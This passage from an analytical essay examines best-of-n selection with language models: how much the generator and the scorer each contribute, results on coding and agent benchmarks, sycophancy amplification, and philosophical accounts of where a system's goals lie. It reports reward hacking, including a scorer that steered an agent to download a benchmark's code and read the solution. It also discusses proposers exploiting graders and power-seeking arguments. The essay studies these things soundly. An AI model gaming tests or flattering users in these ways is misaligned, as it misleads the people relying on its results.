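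Giving the judge new information helped more. Sunkaraneni and colleagues let it look at the code repository as well as the proposed changes, using a fixed set of candidates from another generator, Qwen3.6-27B. The share of bugs fixed rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and selection achieved 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%.

They also applied the same selection rules to candidates from four generators, eight per bug:

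| Generator | Random pick | Language-model comparisons | Shortest change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 69.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 29.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 74.8% |

"Pick the shortest change" is the same scorer in every row, but it gains nearly seven points over a random pick with Gemma and loses 24 with Qwen3.6-35B, perhaps because that model's shortest changes are often unfinished. Whether a scorer is good therefore depends on which mistakes the generator makes. The first two generators have almost equal coverage, yet selection gets 3.4 points more from GPT-5.4 nano, a difference that a developer comparing generators by coverage alone would miss.

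### The generator as prior, the score as evidence

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possibility before seeing any evidence, and multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) applies this to training with a reward model. Tomasz Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes tuning a language model to a reward as essentially a Bayesian problem. The original model is the prior, the exponentiated score acts as the evidence, and the result is the exponentially tilted distribution.

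The reading is easiest to use with logarithms. For two answers A and B, generator probabilities $Q$ and a tilt of strength $\lambda$,

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\frac{Q(A)}{Q(B)} + \lambda\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The generator contributes a log-probability, the scorer contributes $\lambda$ times the score, and the two add. If the generator writes B twenty times as often as A, A's log-probability is about 3 nats lower. With $\lambda = 1$, A must then score about three points higher than B for the two to be equally likely after selection.

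*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the result for the training version describes where training with an explicit KL penalty ends up if it converges. In practice, stopping training early at a chosen KL divergence often has much the same effect as a penalty.

If there are no ties, the best-of-$n$ distribution is exactly a Bayesian posterior. The prior is the generator's distribution, and the evidence is that the answer outscored $n-1$ independent answers from the same generator. An answer at score quantile $u$ does this with probability $u^{n-1}$.

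The evidence against a low-scoring answer is much stronger than the evidence for a high-scoring one. At n = 64, the update lowers the log-probability of a median-scoring answer by 39.5 nats but raises that of the highest-scoring possible answer by only 4.2. The update depends only on how answers score, so if the scorer is wrong, correct Bayesian reasoning leads to a bad answer.

### Counting nats

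The generator can contribute far more information to an answer than the scorer does. Suppose an answer is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the generator's choices contribute an average of half a nat per token, an illustrative figure equivalent to giving each chosen token a probability of about 61%. The generator then contributes 250 nats in total and would write that exact text about once in $10^{109}$ attempts. Best-of-64 selection adds at most 3.2 nats, or 1.3% as much. Adding 250 nats by selection alone would take about $10^{109}$ samples.

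Arguably, most of those 250 nats are chance, such as whether a sentence begins with "Because" or "Since", and the generator's contribution is the nonsense it avoids. By that measure, the generator contributes far more. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random string of 500 tokens carries about 5,760 nats, and the generator reduces this to 250.

The small share is misleading, though, because readers care about only a few features of an answer. The KL divergence of a whole answer is never less than the divergence of any one of its features. For a feature that selection moves from probability $p$ to $q$, the cost is

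$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In the winter example, best-of-64 raises the share of answers with the wrong daylight figure from 5% to 96%. That change accounts for 2.7 of the 3.2 nats the scorer contributes, and the generator determines nearly everything else about the text.

Best-of-n can select for several features at once using the same n samples. Suppose the generator is evenly split on each of four independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the answer recommends a product or agrees with the user. On average, one answer in 16 has all four. If the scorer ranks those answers first, best-of-64 returns one 98% of the time.

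Because of the n-fold ceiling, the budget doesn't stretch to features that the generator almost never produces.

### A study of agents choosing each action

The results reported for the earlier swap tests are mostly success rates, but a November 2026 study by Bhandari and colleagues also examined what the scorer chose and how the agent's behaviour changed. The generators were Qwen3.6-35B and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B. The scorers were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which each solve more than 80% of the test tasks when run as agents. The agents used per-turn selection with n = 4 or 8, and the researchers ran each setting four times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In earlier trials, n = 2 had made almost no difference.

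| Scorer | n | K2-Horizon-375B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 78.1% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 77.8% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8 | 77.2% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 76.1% | 52.2% |

Bhandari and colleagues summarize the gains in pass rate as 5–10%. In percentage points, the gains range from 2.8 to 4.8 for K2-Horizon and from 4.8 to 10.7 for Qwen. Going from four candidates to eight clearly helped only one of the four generator-scorer pairings. Changing the scorer usually shifted the pass rate by less than two points, while changing the generator shifted it by about 20. Qwen's best result was well below K2-Horizon's without selection. Both scorers were strong, so the study doesn't test the effect of a weak one. With selection, the agents generated between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many tokens.

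Bhandari and colleagues isolated the scorers' preferences by comparing each choice with a random pick from the same candidates. The scorers more often chose actions that edited a file, ran a test or installed a package, less often chose ones that only read files, and avoided malformed commands. These preferences partly reflect the instructions, which asked for real progress and told the scorers to mark down repeated failures and early submissions.

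Some preferences had no such source. The chosen commands were longer than average, often because they chained several steps together. With K2-Horizon, the chosen actions also came with more of the generator's private reasoning, which the scorers never saw, so selection changed a trait that the scorers didn't measure.

Agents needed about 40% fewer turns at n = 4 and 50% fewer at n = 8. On 36 hard tasks, K2-Horizon repeated a failed action in 24% of attempts without selection and in about 10% with selection at n = 4, as classified by a language-model judge. Qwen's rate fell from 42% to about 26%. The largest improvement depended on the generator. K2-Horizon had sometimes kept investigating until it ran out of room for more text, and this almost stopped at n = 8. Qwen more often submitted wrong work, and its share of wrong submissions fell from 45% to 35%. The scorers could reduce these failures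 because the generators also proposed better actions.

The scorers' preference for action sometimes hurt results. One task required a report that labelled its sources "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Six of Qwen's eight candidates used these labels, but five of those six wrote the script without running it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that ran its script immediately but used the labels "a", "b" and "c". It later accepted the finished work because the agent's own check passed. The attempt failed, though Qwen had passed this task in all four runs without selection.

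A preference for visible progress might also reward cheating. Bhandari and colleagues had a language-model judge check all 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, such as tampering with the tests or fetching the published solution. It flagged four of the 430 attempts without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). Nine of those 13 came at n = 4 and only four at n = 8.

So selection didn't increase reward hacking here. The rate could have gone up several-fold if the scorers had ranked reward-hacking actions first. There are enough data to rule that out, but not a modest rise. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two scorers, so the judge and that scorer could both have missed a trick that this model doesn't recognize as cheating.

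In one of the 13 cases, the scorer led the agent to the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the scorer chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, on the grounds that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that led the agent to download the code and read the solution.

### Scorer biases in the selected answers

A scorer's biases are easiest to see when the task has a simple pass/fail criterion that the scorer weighs differently. In one test by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, a model must write a sentence that includes certain words. The first candidate succeeded 80.5% of the time, but the candidate that a language-model judge picked after comparing five succeeded 73.0% of the time. The judge was evidently choosing sentences for some quality other than including the words.

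*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is a more serious bias, and one experiment separates the generator's contribution to it from the scorer's. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) prompted an early version of Claude to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers to each one, and used different scorers to select an answer. On the hardest misconceptions, a scorer that always prefers the truth still selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. With the reward model from Claude 2's training, the figure was about 75%. About 25 of those 75 percentage points therefore come from the generator, and the rest come from the scorer.

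When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from a model without the sycophantic prompt, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. Sycophancy fell further when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored, even though the candidates and the reward model's weights stayed the same.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show what decides the direction. They prove that the change in any trait under best-of-n equals the covariance that the Price equation gives. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a false claim, this covariance can be written as

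$$n\,p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[u^{n-1} \mid \text{agrees}] - \mathbb{E}[u^{n-1} \mid \text{corrects}]\right)$$

Here $p$ is how often the generator agrees on its own, and $u$ is the quantile, as before. Sycophancy rises when agreeing answers are more common near the top of the ranking, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends only on the generator. With n = 2, the bracket is the chance that a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one, minus one half. Suppose that chance is 60%. Selection then raises the agreement rate from 50% to 55% for a generator that agrees half the time, but only from 2% to 2.4% for one that agrees 2% of the time. The scorer's bias is the same in both cases, but at small n it has little effect if the generator rarely gives in to the user.

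Shapira and colleagues report that reward models commonly score agreement higher than correction, and that the size of this gap predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts. They propose subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above the generator's own level.

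## Whether the system's goals belong to the scorer or the generator

Swapping one component at a time shows how much each contributes to a result, but it doesn't settle whose goals the system pursues, because people mean different things by "goal." In the winter example, best-of-64 returns a wrong figure for London's daylight 96% of the time, although nobody wanted wrong figures. Someone who saw only the returned answers might conclude that the system was trying to impress its readers.

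In the weakest sense, a system's goal is just a pattern in what it returns. Best-of-64 returns polished answers far more often than the generator alone does, so in this sense polish is its goal. Such patterns are easy to find, though, even in objects without goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call that its goal, because the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider.

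In a stronger sense, the system's goal belongs to whatever causes the pattern, so changing that cause would redirect the system. If a developer replaces the scorer with one that checks facts, best-of-64 will return accurate answers instead, as long as the generator writes some.

In the strongest sense of having a goal, a component represents an outcome and acts to bring it about, as a person does when studying for an exam. Best-of-n does not require any component to do this. A reward model may encode something like polish, and a generator may encode what readers tend to admire, but selection works the same way if neither does.

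### The case for the scorer

The clearest example is the Outcome Pump, a fictional device from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If the pump resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. The pump works by rewind-and-repeat, with the future as the generator.

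In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Ruling out explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the values behind it. In a May 2024 note, he adds that the story is about how complicated human values are, and so about what one would need to get an AI to want, not what it could understand.

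The pump has a generator, which is the range of things that might happen next, as well as a criterion. Nothing in the pump can want anything, so if there is a goal behind its results, the criterion seems the only place for it, but the generator also affects which results are likely. Suppose firefighters would carry the mother out in one future in ten, and the gas main would explode in one in a million. If the pump keeps any future in which she is outside, only about one kept future in 100,000 has the explosion.

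The story's criterion also rewards distance, so the result depends on how steeply a future's chance of surviving rises with distance. In Yudkowsky's example of a machine that pays out money, a payout ten times as large is ten times as likely to escape a reset. If distance follows the same rule, an explosion that throws her ten times as far as the firefighters would carry her still accounts for at most one kept future in 10,000, though so gentle a rise would also often leave her in the building. If instead every extra ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to survive, an explosion that throws her 60 metres further than the firefighters would carry her becomes ten times as likely as the rescue.

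So the criterion causes the disaster when selection is strong or when the candidate futures are already dangerous. Sampling from a language model trained on human writing is probably safer than sampling futures from physics, at least at small n.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more formal argument that is relevant to the scorer. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging one of its inputs, such as which outcome has which utility, redirects its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The paper's example is Pac-Man, in which the character can run into a ghost and die, or turn the other way and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer goes to the ghost under two of them and to fruit under the other four.

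Turner and Tadepalli prove that a similar tendency holds for many other procedures, including quantilizers and one that draws k options at random and takes the best. They use this result to argue that sufficiently capable training methods will tend to produce agents that seek power, because more outcomes are available to an agent that stays alive and keeps its options open. In best-of-n, the scorer seems to set the goal, because changing only the scorer can change the selected output from cherries to apples.

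However, the proof for best-of-k assumes that every option is equally likely in each draw. Suppose instead that the generator goes to the ghost 90% of the time and to each fruit 5% of the time. With best-of-2, the ghost is the most common result under all six assignments, and it is selected 81% of the time even when it ranks last. Fruit is the more common result under four of the six assignments, as it is for the maximizer, only when n is at least 14.

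With some generators, the scorer has even less influence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss an older learning algorithm that never leaves the first room in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewarding it for treasure elsewhere cannot redirect it there.

A developer can also redirect the system by keeping the scorer and changing the generator's instructions. Retargetability therefore identifies places to steer from, and best-of-n can be steered from both the scorer and the generator. Someone who thinks the goals belong to the scorer could reply that the two aren't equivalent, because the old scorer still selects among answers written under new instructions, while a new scorer can redirect the system using only candidates that the generator already writes.

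### Caring about the verdict

Some alignment researchers have argued against designs in which one component proposes plans and optimizes only for the grade another component gives them. A cook who wants only a certain critic's stars might serve the same dishes for years as a cook who wants to serve good food, until the first cook notices that the critic adds a star for truffle oil and starts using it. The more capable the proposer, the more ability it can put into finding the grader's mistakes, so the researchers advise against the design even with a very good grader.

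In ordinary best-of-n, the generator writes the same answers whether or not anything scores them. An answer that exploits the scorer does so by luck, and selection makes such an answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Similarly, someone who views five flats and rents the one that makes the best impression isn't looking for a flat that gives false impressions. If they viewed five thousand, they might well end up with one, but they still wouldn't have wanted it.

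Critics point out that the alternative, a generator that cares about good answers, has a similar weakness. A developer has to instil that concern through some training signal, and the generator may end up caring about something similar instead, such as answers that look good. A grader also doesn't need to be perfect, only good enough that the proposer it works with can't find its errors. Both points seem right to me, but the errors still behave differently in the two cases.

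A generator whose goals differ slightly from what its developer wanted has no reason to look for cases where the two conflict, whereas a generator that seeks the scorer's approval has strong reason to look for outputs that score well but that the developer wouldn't want.

### The case for the generator

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagines a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entry requirement explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, which depends on that child's lessons and family.

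In best-of-n selection, the scorer's choices explain why users see so many wrong figures for the hours of daylight in London, but the generator wrote each of those figures before the scorer had any influence.

A scorer that reads only the text can't distinguish between the purposes behind it. Suppose one generator recommends a heat pump because it suits the user's house, and another because its supplier has instructed it to sell heat pumps. If they write identical text, they get identical scores. Selection passes on whatever purpose lay behind the answer and adds none of its own. A generator that models its scorer may even aim at the score, which is adversarial Goodhart within the system, or may never offer some candidates.

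The philosopher Karen Neander argued against Sober that selection explains more when it is cumulative. In evolution, selection affects which organisms reproduce, and so which new variations are likely to arise. An eye takes many steps to evolve, and the later steps would have been very unlikely if selection hadn't preserved the earlier ones.

Sober's point holds for a single round of best-of-n because no later steps follow the selection, as they do in per-turn selection. In the earlier example of twelve particular actions in a row, the generator writes the twelfth action itself, but it would almost never get that far without selection. Selection therefore helps explain why the generator proposed what it did.

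The case for attributing the system's goals to the generator also weakens as n grows. If a generator typed letters at random and a scorer picked out a good sonnet after however many attempts it took, it would be odd to call the generator the source of the sonnet's theme, even though it typed every letter. Real systems are far from this extreme, but even the three nats of selection in best-of-64 can be enough to determine one feature that somebody cares about.

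### The case for the whole system, or for neither part

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each and keep the best, as a search algorithm does. A control process gets one attempt and has to steer as it goes, like a guided missile.

In Demski's distinction between selection and control, choosing among finished answers is selection, and needs no component that foresees the result. Selecting an agent's actions turn by turn combines selection with control, because the scorer compares several possible actions but the agent carries out only one and may be unable to undo it. The boundary depends on the point of reference, since eight programs run in a sandbox are real attempts relative to the test suite but not relative to the user. The distinction describes how the system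 optimizes, and doesn't assign the goal to the scorer or the generator.

Kenton and colleagues offer a test that does assign goals. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse can learn this, it goes left instead. To separate what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it, the experimenter cuts causal links. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so the ice mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

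We can apply the test to best-of-n by treating the choice among candidates as the possible decision. If a developer changes how the score depends on the answer, the choice changes, even if nothing further depends on the score. If the score stops depending on the answer, the choice no longer responds to changes in the score. By this test, the selection step makes a decision and optimizes the score. The generator's candidates are part of the environment, like the ice.

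The verdict depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If a model leaves out the variable that an agent optimizes, their procedure labels whatever feeds into that variable as the goal. An analyst who left out the score but included polish could conclude that polish was the system's goal.

They also analyse a system in which an *actor* picks actions on the advice of a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model these are two agents, an actor that only follows advice and a critic that only tries to predict accurately. In a coarser model they form a single agent that tries to influence the world. Best-of-n with a reward model has much the same structure. The reward model predicts what people will like, and the selection step picks the answer with the highest prediction. Together they steer towards answers people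 will like, which neither does alone. This is probably the best argument for assigning the goal to the whole system.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure takes a candidate goal and builds a family of predictions, from random behaviour to perfect pursuit of the goal, each as random as possible for its level of success. It then finds the prediction that fits best, and records how much better this does than assuming random behaviour:

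$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(\text{action}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is the prediction for a mouse that pursues the goal with strength $\beta$. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change these scores.

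For a language model, random behaviour would mean random strings, and nearly all the improvement over those comes from the generator. If the baseline is instead the generator's own distribution, and the goal is a high log quantile, the best-fitting prediction matches best-of-n exactly, and the measure equals the KL divergence, or 1.20 nats at n = 8. The baseline therefore determines which component gets most of the credit, and the right baseline depends on the question. Comparing with the generator shows what selection added, but predicting the next answer requires the generator's contribution too.

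A measure of goal-directedness is meaningless if it allows any goal, because every generator would then count as perfectly pursuing the goal of writing what it is likely to write. MacDermott and colleagues handle unknown goals by searching only within a specified class, so the result is only as meaningful as that class. Their measure also depends only on behaviour, so it can't show whether a goal causes the behaviour or merely describes it.

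### Five systems

The table applies the causal questions to five arrangements. In the last one, a developer has trained the generator on selected answers and then removed the scorer.

| System | Effect of replacing the old scorer | Effect of a change in how answers work out in practice | Where a component could represent a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite as scorer | Immediate | Immediate, if the tests run under the new conditions | Generator |
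| Learned reward model | Immediate | None until someone retrains it | Reward model or generator |
| Language model as judge | Immediate | Immediate, if the judge receives the news | Judge or generator |
| One model in both roles | Immediate | Immediate, if the judging prompt contains the news | One set of weights |
| Generator trained on selected answers | None until someone retrains it | None until someone retrains it | Generator |

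Suppose the scorer is a test suite, and a new version of a software library renames a function. Programs that use the old name now fail, so the system starts returning programs that use the new one, if the generator writes any. The system passes the causal test, although the suite doesn't represent the library. The suite also can't distinguish a program that solves the problem from one that merely recognizes the tests. Sober's distinction implies that any difference in purpose between those two programs comes from the generator.

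**Reward model.** Kenton and colleagues point out that if somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat doesn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. A frozen reward model doesn't adapt either. If a product's new users prefer shorter answers, it still gives higher scores to the answers its original raters liked. A system that includes retraining does adapt, and part of its goal comes from the raters and whoever chose them.

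**A language-model judge** is the easiest of the five scorers to retarget, because a one-sentence edit to its prompt can redirect it. But its criterion includes more than the written instructions. In the study of agents that select each action, the judges favoured longer commands, which nobody had asked for. The judge may also have aims of its own from training, so the question of where the system's goals come from applies within the scorer too.

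When one model both writes and judges the samples, replacing it changes both roles, so the swap test can't separate them. Changing only the judging prompt still can. Kenton and colleagues propose a procedure that merges decisions serving the same utility into one agent. They regard this as a mistake when a person and a robot share a utility, but it seems reasonable for one model that follows the same instructions in both roles. If the model is instead prompted to look for flaws when judging, the two roles have different criteria, and it may be better to describe them as two agents. Sober's distinction still applies because writing comes before choosing, but both explanations lead back to the same weights.

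Training the generator on selected answers makes selection cumulative. Neander's objection then applies in full, because the scorer's past choices help explain why the generator writes as it does. Kenton and colleagues would generally count the training process that adapts the generator as an agent, but not the frozen generator.

Changing a prompt can have the same effect without any training. Wahi reports that a prompt revision in a production system raised a judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's preference for these words was then part of the generator's instructions, so it affected every later answer, with or without selection.

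### Where the views agree and diverge

For one round of best-of-n with a generator that takes no account of its scorer, the views hardly conflict. The scorer determines which way the answers shift, and the generator supplies the answers and any purposes behind them. The views seem to disagree mostly because the word "goal" is used for both the direction of the shift and the purposes behind the answers.

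Views about what gives a system its goals disagree most clearly about a model that imitates best-of-8 perfectly. The imitator produces each answer with the same probability as the original system. A view based on patterns or prediction therefore has to assign both systems the same goals. The causal view doesn't have to, because replacing the scorer changes which answers the original system selects but has no effect on the imitator.

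The two systems may also behave differently on prompts unlike those used in training, because the original still applies its scorer while the imitator relies on whatever it learned. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. An imitator of the winter system might have learned to write polished prose or to write what the reward model would score highly, and its outputs on the training prompts would look the same either way.

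The causal sense seems the most useful to a developer who has found a fault, because it predicts what a repair will do. Replacing a biased scorer fixes the original system immediately if the generator writes good answers often enough. The imitator will keep the bias until someone retrains it.
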